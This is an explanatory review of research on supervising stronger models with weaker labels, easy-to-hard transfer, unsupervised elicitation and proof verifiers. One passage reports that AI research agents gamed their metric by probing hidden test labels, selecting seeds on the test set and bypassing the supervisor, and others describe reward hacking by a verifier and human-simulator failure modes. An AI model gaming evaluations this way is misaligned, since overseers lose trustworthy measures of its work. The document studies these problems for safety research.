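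PGR becomes meaningless when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is very small. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a PGR of 1,537.5% for one reward model. The supervisor picked the right answer in 87.97% of comparisons, the student in 89.20% and the ceiling in 88.05%. The formula divides the student's gain of 1.23 points by a gap of 0.08 points, which is about one of the 1,222 comparisons in the test set. Each accuracy is an average over three training runs, with standard deviations of between 0.42 and 0.77 points. If the ceiling had been 0.42 points higher, the same student would have had a PGR of 246%, and if it had been 0.42 points lower, −362%. It therefore helps to look at the three accuracies as well as the ratio.

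### Results without any special method

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. They began with what they call naive fine-tuning, in which the strong model simply trains on the weak model's labels.

The results were best on 22 standard language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The experimenters turned each into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would score 50%. PGR rose with the size of the student. It was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and far larger students, and often above 50% for the largest students.

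In chess, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Some students of very weak supervisors even played worse than the same model did before fine-tuning, because the model had already seen many chess games in pretraining. PGR does not register this loss, since it compares the student with its supervisor and not with its own starting point. (In a different kind of weak-to-strong training, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, saw a model's score on a mathematics competition fall from 56.7% to about 50% when it learned to imitate a weaker model.)

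The third task was reward modelling, using the human comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. This task is the closest of the three to the proposal, and it had the worst results. PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%, even when supervisor and student were close in size. Burns and colleagues list as an open question why this result differs from the one on language tasks. They conclude that simple RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

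The "true" labels in this task are human preferences. A student with a PGR of 100% would therefore predict human raters' choices only as well as a model trained directly on those choices. The experiment tests whether a model trained on below-human labels can reach human-level judgement, so any conclusion about whether a model trained on human labels can reach superhuman judgement is an extrapolation.

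### Helping the student to disagree

Burns and colleagues then tried to improve on naive fine-tuning. Their most successful method on the language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student partly on the weak label and partly on its own verdict:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{weak label} + \alpha \times \text{student's own verdict, rounded to 0 or 1}.$$

For example, suppose the supervisor gives a program a 30% chance of being unsafe and the student gives it 80%. Naive fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 30%. For the largest students, the weight $\alpha$ on the student's own prediction rises to 0.75 early in training. If that prediction rounds to 1, the target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, which is close to the student's original 80%. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about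 25% to nearly 80%.

The method made small students slightly worse, and it helped little or even did harm when supervisor and student were close in size. Because it reinforces the student's existing predictions, it can help only if the student is mostly right when it confidently disagrees with the supervisor. The rounding also depends on knowing roughly how common each answer is. On the balanced language tasks, the experimenters rounded the highest-scoring half of each batch to 1 and the rest to 0. If only one program in a hundred were unsafe, this rule would label 49 safe programs in every hundred as unsafe. For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the proportions from the weak labels, but the estimated share of unsafe programs would be too low if the supervisor missed a whole class of backdoors.

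For chess, a method called bootstrapping worked better. The smallest model supervised a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for a larger one still, with two intermediate models between the smallest and the largest. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the student, whereas it had levelled off under naive fine-tuning. Bootstrapping resembles an old idea for aligning superhuman systems, in which each generation helps to supervise a slightly more capable one. But in preliminary tests it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. In both of those, PGR under naive fine-tuning had not fallen as the gap between supervisor and student grew, so smaller steps could help less.

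Generative fine-tuning did help with reward modelling. Before being trained on the weak labels, the student was trained to predict the text of all the candidate answers in the dataset, without any information about which ones people had preferred. This was meant to make the relevant concepts more prominent inside the model, and it raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. Some of that gain might come from the answers themselves, because people or stronger models had written some of them.

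PGR on reward modelling reached 30% to 40% only when the experimenters also stopped training at the point where accuracy on the true labels was highest. They call this cheating because it requires the true labels. Stopping there helped because students often got better and then worse during a single pass through the data, as they began to learn their supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, it gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest. Someone training a superhuman evaluator would face the same decline but couldn't directly see when it began.

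Several other ideas failed in preliminary tests. One was to have the student rephrase each question and train it to give the same verdict on both versions. Such consistency is central to the theory of Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, but training for it did not improve results on the language tasks the experimenters tried. Standard ways of limiting how far a model moves from its starting point, such as stronger weight decay, did not help much either.

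Burns and colleagues also examined an assumption in the theorem of Charikar and colleagues, that the right verdict can be read easily from a model's internal features. With the model frozen, a linear readout trained on true labels was right 72% of the time on average, against 82% for full fine-tuning. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the readout on true ones, it was right 78% of the time. So fine-tuning on weak labels made the right verdict easier to read from the model's features, although the readout still needed true labels, and the student's own verdicts were less accurate than the readout's.

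### Mistakes that the student can predict

On all three tasks, Burns and colleagues found that naively fine-tuned students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of cases and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must have copied at least a third of its mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them and training rewarded them for it.

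Experiments with artificial supervisors tested how much the kind of mistake matters. One experiment used a mid-sized model's internal features on a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of these features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student did little better than the supervisor. When the supervisor's mistakes were replaced with an equal number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

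They then combined the two by adding random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student was roughly as accurate as this supervisor had been before they added the noise. It removed the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones, as expected from the results on variance and bias in the previous section.

Another experiment on the language tasks varied which labels were wrong but kept the number of wrong labels fixed. The experimenters flipped labels at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest questions, on those where the strong ceiling model was least sure, or on those where it was most confidently right. PGR varied widely between these versions. When the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, the student learned the pattern much faster than it learned the mistakes of a real weak model. This is worrying for code review, because people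 probably miss more flaws in longer programs.

In the most extreme test, the experimenters ended every question with a sentence that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked the model what it thought. The strong model could then match the supervisor's labels perfectly by repeating the verdict. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with naive fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. Results with the confidence loss varied a good deal between tasks, and on several it still recovered a meaningful part of the gap. The added sentence didn't change the strong model's knowledge of the answers, so that knowledge is evidently not enough when an easier rule fits the training labels.

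A program won't come with its reviewer's verdict printed at the end, so a model would have to predict the verdict, which may be much harder than reading it. The test therefore gives a lower extreme, and the random mistakes give an upper one. A developer cannot tell from a supervisor's accuracy alone where human mistakes about superhuman work would fall between these extremes.

### An automated search for better methods

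By 2026, AI systems could run this kind of experiment themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was a small open Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

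As a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents each worked in a separate computing environment, with a vague suggestion of where to start, and shared findings on a forum. They could submit predictions to a server that held the true labels and returned a PGR. After five more days, or 800 hours of combined agent time, their best method reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was unequal because the people were tuning earlier methods, while the agents had access to this work and could build on its results. The experiment does show that naive fine-tuning leaves much room for improvement, even on preference data.

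Many of the agents' methods use the strong model's own opinions to decide which weak labels to believe. The following four had PGRs of between 68% and 93%:

- *93%:* The method looks for a pattern in the strong model's internal activations that seems to separate better answers from worse ones, without using true labels, and gives less weight to weak labels that conflict with it. It then adjusts the student so that its verdict stays the same when the two answers swap places. If the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first, it should also give A 80% when A comes second.
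- *78%:* The method asks the untrained strong model for its preference in several different ways. It uses the replies to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, and trains the student on the corrected labels. It then repeats the correction twice using the student's own predictions.
- *75%:* The method keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's internal picture of the data, for instance because similar examples have the same label.
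- *68%:* The student trains first on the half of the data where the supervisor is most confident, and then on all of it at a lower learning rate.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports tests of two of these methods on new tasks, to see whether they work beyond the data on which the agents found them. The researchers could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 94% at checking mathematical answers and 47% at checking code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other reached 75% on mathematics but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relies heavily on the strong model's judgements before any training, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics.

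The researchers also tried only one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training system and preference data about helpfulness. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. The two accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective one, while Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method with a PGR of 78%. Again, the model's untrained preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they asked for those preferences badly, since they had the model choose A or B in a single word without reasoning first.

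The agents also gamed the metric:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and had the student choose it without using the supervisor at all.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests to find out which were right.
- Some agents trained the same model many times with different random seeds and kept the one with the best score on the test set.
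- Some worked out hidden test labels by submitting both possible answers to a single question and seeing which gave the higher PGR.

Anthropic reports that the researchers found and disqualified such entries. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so even without cheating, their search in effect used the test set to choose between methods. The 97% therefore probably somewhat overestimates how well the method would do on fresh data of the same kind. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, because the agents had developed the methods on chat preferences.

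A more basic difficulty is that the agents made progress because they could check their ideas against true labels held on a server. Burns and colleagues likewise checked their methods against true labels many times, though they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of these checks. For programs that nobody can judge, researchers would have to develop a method on tasks with known answers and then rely on it elsewhere. When the agents' methods were used elsewhere, the results ranged from nearly complete success to harm.

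### Reward models tested on other people's preferences

Most of these experiments train and test a student on the same kind of data. Le and colleagues studied what happens to a reward model when the test data differ from the training data. They used three datasets of preferences about helpful answers and three about harmless ones. For each test, they trained a supervisor and a student on one dataset, then evaluated both on unused comparisons from it and on the other two datasets in the same group. They used a pair of Llama models and a pair of Qwen models, and each student had eight billion parameters.

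The table illustrates the result with the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets. It gives the percentage of comparisons each model judged correctly. ANCHOR is the remedy Le and colleagues propose.

| Model trained on HelpSteer3 | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student, naive fine-tuning | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
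| Student, ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Strong ceiling | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

With naive fine-tuning, the student beat its supervisor on all three datasets, but on Anthropic Helpful it was barely better than guessing. Some other students improved only on the dataset they were trained on. A Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless gained 3.1 points over its supervisor there but nothing on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. The student with the PGR of 1,537.5% did 0.4 points worse than its supervisor on Anthropic Harmless. One Qwen student did slightly worse than its supervisor on its own training dataset but gained 3.6 points on another. Results on familiar data therefore predicted results on unfamiliar data poorly.

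Weak labels account for only a small part of the students' shortfall on unfamiliar datasets. Le and colleagues compared each student with a strong model trained on true labels from the dataset used for testing. After naive fine-tuning, students scored an average of 6.37 points lower than this model on unfamiliar datasets. A strong model trained on true labels from the student's own training dataset scored 5.22 points lower, so the weak labels added just 1.15 points to the gap. In one case, the large Qwen model trained on true HelpSteer3 labels did worse on Anthropic Helpful than the small supervisor did (58.4% against 59.4%).

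Some of the 5.22 points may come from disagreement between the datasets about what a good answer is. HelpSteer3 contains graded judgements from several annotators, Anthropic Helpful contains simple human choices, and UltraFeedback contains labels from GPT-4. HelpSteer3's prompts are also more than three times as long as those in the other two. The experiment changes all of these at once, so it cannot separate their effects. A superhuman evaluator would not face a change in what "unsafe" means, but it would have to generalise from programs that people can assess to programs that they cannot, and these figures suggest that perfect labels on the former may not be enough.

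ANCHOR (short for Representation Anchoring) rests on the idea that pretraining gives the strong model broadly useful features, and that fine-tuning on one dataset distorts them. During training, the method keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares its internal activations with the student's as both read the same answer. The student's loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on weak labels} + \lambda \times \text{average squared distance from the frozen copy's activations},$$

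where the distance covers only the final layer and only the words of the answers. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.0001 in the main experiments. Larger values hold the student too close to the original model and make it worse at the task. The method adds about 14% to the training time and nothing afterwards, because the developer discards the frozen copy.

With ANCHOR, the average shortfall on unfamiliar datasets fell from 6.37 to 5.45 points, and the part due to weak labels fell from 1.15 to 0.23. On familiar data, the students slightly outperformed the strong ceiling on average. ANCHOR removes most of the damage from weak labels but leaves most of the difficulty of transfer. It does not always help, as the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful with ANCHOR and 59.4% without it.

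All of these figures measure accuracy on fixed sets of comparisons, and whether such reward models survive optimisation is a separate matter.

### Two differences from the real case

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experimental setup differs from people supervising a superhuman model. Both could make the results look better than they should.

Future models may find it easy to imitate humans. The students in these experiments had never specifically learned to predict a small model's mistakes, but a future model will have read a great deal of human writing, including code reviews, arguments and errors, and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that larger students copy fewer mistakes, since the trend might not hold when the supervisor is human. The test in which copying was trivial shows how much could be lost if models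 copy their supervisors' mistakes.

However, a model that predicts people well is presumably also good at recognising unsafe code, so a stronger model is not automatically more likely to imitate people. Burns and colleagues suggest testing the analogy by having people supervise a strong model on material they only partly understand, for example with labels from third-grade pupils. The supervisors would then make human mistakes, while the experimenters would still know the correct answers.

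The other difference is that today's models have seen human-level answers in pretraining. Their training text almost certainly includes science questions similar to those in the experiments, along with correct answers, so the weak labels may only have had to indicate which task to perform. In a separate test on seven of the language tasks, showing the largest models five correctly labelled examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning them on the true labels, which gives this explanation some support. Knowledge that no human has written down might be much harder to elicit.

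Burns and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in an experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The students were two newer vision models that had learned from images without category labels. With AlexNet's labels, one student reached 60.7% accuracy against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for PGRs of 57.8% and 41.5%. Weak labels can therefore elicit knowledge that a model learned without seeing any labels.

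This weakens the objection without removing it. The categories were things like animals and household objects, which people can recognise and whose members tend to look alike. It is less clear that pretraining would group programs by whether they contain a backdoor. The automated study points to the same uncertainty, because its methods did worst where the strong model's predictions were poor before it was trained on the task. Nobody knows how good those predictions would be for programs that no one can judge.

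## Experiments with labels for easy cases only, or with no labels

In the experiments above, the supervisor labels every case and gets some of them wrong. Human reviewers might instead judge short programs well and have no useful opinion on a million lines of code. Some researchers imitate this by giving a model correct labels for easy cases only, then testing it on hard cases whose answers the researchers know. Others give the model no labels and look for a set of verdicts that are consistent with one another.

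### Evaluators trained on easier mathematics

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Levels 1 to 3 represented the problems that people can supervise, and the models received worked solutions to them. For levels 4 and 5, the models received at most the questions, without solutions.

Sun and colleagues used the easy problems to train generators, which write solutions, and evaluators, which score them. Each evaluator predicts whether the final answer is right, whether each step is right, or both. They hoped that judging a solution is easier than writing one, so an evaluator's skill might carry over to harder problems better than a generator's.

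The simplest use of an evaluator is to choose between answers. Suppose a generator writes five solutions to a hard problem. Three end in 12, and the evaluator scores them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The other two end in 15 and score 0.7 and 0.6. A majority vote picks 12, but a vote weighted by the scores picks 15, by 1.3 to 0.5. With weighted voting among 1,024 solutions per problem, a generator with 34 billion parameters was right on 52.5% of 500 test problems from all difficulty levels, compared with 46.0% for a plain majority vote among 256 solutions. Some of that difference may come from the larger number of solutions, but weighted voting was also more accurate when the numbers were equal, and its advantage was larger on the hard problems.

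Sun and colleagues also used the evaluators as reward models. The table gives the percentage of problems that a seven-billion-parameter generator solved after different kinds of training. PPO and DPO are algorithms for training a model on rewards or preferences.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| Then PPO on easy questions, rewarded for correct final answers | 50.8 | 15.3 |
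| Then PPO on all questions, with the evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| Then DPO on easy questions, with the evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| Then DPO on all questions, with the evaluator | 49.6 | 10.7 |

The best of these models solved 34.0% of the test problems, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model of this kind, which had trained on all five levels. But most of the improvement was on easy problems. Judging from the accuracies, the test had about 262 hard problems, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% on these is about three problems. With a different set of training solutions, the rise was from 12.2% to 14.9%, or about seven problems. Under DPO, the generator solved about eleven fewer hard problems when the hard questions were added, with the evaluator as their only source of reward.

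Sun and colleagues chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 other problems from all five levels, so the method still used known answers to hard problems. They mainly measured whether an evaluator led to better answers, not how often its verdicts on individual steps were right, so the results do not show how many bad solutions an evaluator would miss.

Sun and colleagues got a similar result with programming problems. They trained an evaluator on introductory problems and had it choose the best of 16 programs. By the stricter of two measures, this raised the larger model's success rate from 6.0% to 10.7% on interview-level problems and from 1% to 3% on competition problems, of which there were only 100.

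### Whether skill carries over from easy to hard

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much a model loses if it trains on easy questions when the test is hard. They measured the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy after easy training} - \text{accuracy without training}}{\text{accuracy after hard training} - \text{accuracy without training}},$$

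where all three accuracies are on hard questions. If a model gets 50% without training, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training, SGR is 80%. Unlike PGR, it compares the trained model with its own starting point.

SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college mathematics and physics, and "training" included just showing the model a few solved examples. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and that this works about equally well whatever the difficulty. They also found that easy data could be the better choice when hard labels cost more or contain more errors. In the lecture slides *Scalable Reward Learning*, Hase notes that when training stops is very important with a weak supervisor's labels but not with clean, easy labels, given suitable regularisation.

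However, Hase and colleagues found that performance may begin to decline once the gap in difficulty is large enough. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, examined this more finely and found much weaker transfer. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions, using a formula from educational testing:

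$$P(\text{model answers correctly}) = \sigma(\text{model's ability} - \text{question's difficulty}).$$

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula for preferences. A model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 3. Kordi and colleagues sorted each set of questions into ten groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. Training helped most on the neighbouring groups. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. On one set of difficult multiple-choice questions, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby groups, but their performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range.

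The small amount of training data may explain some of the weakness. The smallest set has 756 questions, so each group contained about 75. The experiments also tested models that answer questions rather than evaluators, which Sun and colleagues' results suggest transfer better.

The questions that are hard for models are mostly not the ones that are hard for people. Kordi and colleagues found that difficulty for models had little correlation with school grade or experts' ratings. This may explain why Hase and colleagues, who relied mainly on human measures, saw such good transfer, since their "hard" questions probably included many that were easy for the model. The mismatch is somewhat encouraging for superhuman evaluators, because the programs people can judge may include many that are difficult for an evaluator, and training could then cover a wide range of difficulty. It is less encouraging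 if a million-line program is much harder than a short one for people and models alike.

The difficulty of training problems can also matter less when the training signal is good. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models learned mathematics from a teacher model's feedback on their own answers. Those that practised on grade-school problems finished within two points of those that practised on very hard ones. But the teacher gave feedback on the hard problems too, which people overseeing a superhuman model could not do.

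### Finding a direction for truth

An evaluator trained without labels could avoid inheriting its supervisors' limits. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) proposed a way to do this. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps and uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no".
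2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no". This removes most of the difference that comes from the word itself.
4. Look for a direction in the activations (a way of weighting and adding the numbers) that gives each version a probability of being true, and choose the direction with the lowest loss.

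If $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the two probabilities, the loss for one question is

$$(p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})^2.$$

The first term penalises contradictions and the second penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. If both are 0.5, there is no contradiction but the loss is 0.25. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 1.13.

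Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was on average 4% more accurate than asking the model. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged the model to give wrong answers, so a model's activations can contain an answer that its output does not. But the loss is the same if all the "true" and "false" labels are swapped, so someone still has to decide which end of the direction means true.

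### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a stronger method, internal coherence maximization (ICM). It looks for a complete set of labels that the pretrained model finds easy to predict from each other. For a set $D$ of cases $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled cases}) - \text{number of contradictions}.$$

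Suppose the model predicts the label of each of four programs after being shown the other three with their labels. If it gives each assigned label a probability of 0.9, the sum of the log probabilities is $4 \ln 0.9$, or about −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern that the model recognises and each probability is 0.6, the sum is about −2.04. Wen and colleagues usually start with $\alpha = 50$, so the scores are about −21 and −102, and the first set of labels scores much higher.

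Labelling everything "safe" would also make each label predictable. The contradiction rules are meant to prevent this and can be very simple. For instance, two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be right, and if answer A is better than B, B is not better than A.

ICM cannot try every possible set of labels, so it begins with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a case, gives it the label the model finds most probable and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It may also keep a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a poor start, but it becomes less likely to do so as the search goes on.

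Llama models trained on ICM's labels did almost as well as models trained on true labels. When checking solutions to school mathematics problems, they were right 77.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% with true labels and 67.0% for CCS. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% for ICM, 92.0% for true labels and 63.0% for CCS. The TruthfulQA result is some evidence that ICM does not simply reproduce popular mistakes, although the pretraining text probably contains corrections of many of them.

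Wen and colleagues also tested a task on which models are much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to say which the man wrote. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the correct answers did not depend on readers' opinions. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, and a model trained on ICM's labels was right 79.7% of the time, close to the 80.5% achieved with true labels. This shows that a model can reach better-than-human judgement without being given labels, at least when it has already learned the relevant pattern in pretraining.

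The test closest to the proposal used Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on high-quality human labels, then used each to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the one without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from a third reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison would not reveal an error that this model shared with the other two.

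When Wen and colleagues tested the reward models on a standard benchmark, the Sonnet version trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the ICM version. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time. ICM beat a Sonnet model trained on 512 human labels by 6% on average. It is therefore most useful when good labels are scarce, but it can only draw on what the model has already learned.

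ICM also fails if the intended concept does not come readily to the model. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the task indicated this preference. The model might be equally unable to guess a developer's particular idea of acceptable risk.

### Several concepts can be consistent

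The main objection to these methods is that a human simulator can pass the consistency test as well as a direct reporter can, because other things besides truth are consistent. Suppose a typical reviewer would accept the statement "this program is secure" and reject its negation. A direction in the activations that tracks the reviewer's opinion gives the two statements probabilities near 1 and 0, so its CCS loss is close to zero even if the program has a backdoor.

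*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, showed that this happens in practice. If the prompt mentions a character's opinion, CCS can detect whether a statement agrees with the character instead of whether it is true.

Wen and colleagues reply that ICM requires more than logical consistency, because each label must also be predictable from all the others. This rules out many accidental patterns, but a reviewer's opinions may also be predictable from each other. They also found that ICM's labels worked better as examples in the model's prompt than true labels with an equal number of random errors added. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If that understanding is wrong, ICM would probably reinforce it.

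*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a more theoretical defence. Many different rules can fit a small set of labels, so a learner needs a reason to prefer one. The paper argues for choosing the behaviour to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability as a whole. This choice has the best worst-case guarantee available in practice, because pretraining uses the largest available sample of data. This explains why methods like ICM can work. But pretraining text also contains many human mistakes, so a model could assign high probability to a typical reviewer's verdicts as a whole.

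*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests how serious the problem is. It compares CCS, related methods and training on labels for easy cases, using data with features that real safety tasks are likely to have.

- *A distracting opinion.* The model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually cost less than 5 points.
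- *Politics instead of truth.* The model judged statements from a fact-checking website. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers of almost every method matched its political leaning better than its truth.
- *Few bad examples.* The task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe. For a random pair, no method that trained on these data ranked the safe sequence higher more than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
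- *Questions without answers.* Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political value judgements. The methods were about as confident on the value judgements as on the mathematics.

One method did better on the malicious commands, ranking 87% of pairs correctly with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% with an eight-billion-parameter model. It trained a probe (a simple readout of the model's activations) on an unrelated easy task, judging whether one number is larger than another. The probe's training did not include the unbalanced data, so the shortage of malicious examples could not affect it.

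This suggests combining the two approaches, using easy labels to exclude irrelevant concepts and consistency to extend the right one to hard cases. Canavan and colleagues tried this, and also tried pooling many different probes, but found that both methods helped only partly. Easy labels can exclude political leaning, but not the human simulator if it agrees with the truth on every easy case.

The tests did not include ICM itself or methods that fine-tune the whole model, so ICM may be more robust. But the tested methods had some help that they would not have in real use. For example, when a method could not tell which end of its direction meant true, Canavan and colleagues used the answers to choose the better end. They warn that an unsupervised method might fail silently. If a company used one to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice, it might not learn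 that the method had failed until a disaster happened.

### A trained verifier for mathematical proofs

In mathematics, an evaluator's verdicts can be checked even when no reader can follow the argument. A computer program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem is established, and people only have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they meant.

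Most proofs are written in ordinary language, which a formal checker cannot read. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to judge such proofs. A model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for generally sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier learned to list the flaws in a proof and give it a score. Its reward was one minus the difference between its score and the mathematician's, so if it gave 0 to a proof that deserved 0.5, it received a reward of 0.5.

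The verifier could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaw it cited. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's criticisms too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented justification earned little or nothing. By the meta-verifier's own measure, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained just as accurate.

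The verifier then served as the reward model for a proof generator. The generator also had to assess its own proof, and this assessment counted for 24% of the reward. A generator that wrote a worthless proof and accurately explained what was wrong with it could earn 0.24, while one that claimed the same proof was perfect earned nothing.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find and human labels took longer to produce. Shao and colleagues replaced them with an automatic procedure:

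1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times, independently.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks several times whether the flaw is real, and a majority of these checks decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a real flaw, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to mathematicians or are left out.

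The procedure assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. Repeating the analysis also helps: if a single analysis has a 10% chance of detecting a certain flaw, the chance that at least one of 64 independent analyses detects it is 99.9%. But if the verifier can never detect that kind of flaw, 64 analyses are no better than one, and the flawed proof enters the training data with a perfect score.

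In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones completely. Shao and colleagues report that they agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but give no figures. The competition results are stronger evidence, because mathematicians graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks, and where a proof was incomplete, the system usually identified the real gap itself. (Some of the paper's other comparisons use the verifier as the judge, so they cannot show whether it is right.)

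These were competition problems, and experts could still grade the answers. A harder test would use new theorems that have both an ordinary-language proof and a formal one.

Material like this could directly test a superhuman evaluator. Researchers could ask a trained verifier to judge the ordinary-language version of a result, then compare its verdict with the formal checker's. This would let them count the verifier's mistakes on work that no mathematician had assessed. They would need false results as well as true ones, and they would have to account for true theorems whose written arguments have gaps.

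### Why there is no proof checker for safety

A proof checker works because mathematicians have agreed on exact rules for what counts as a proof, and everything the checker needs is in the text of the proof. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a safe program. Formal methods can prove that a program never deletes files outside a certain folder, if somebody first writes down that requirement. The program could meet the requirement and still send private data over a connection it is allowed to use. To prove the program safe, a developer would have to list every harmful thing it might do, and for a million lines of code this list may be as hard to judge as the program itself.

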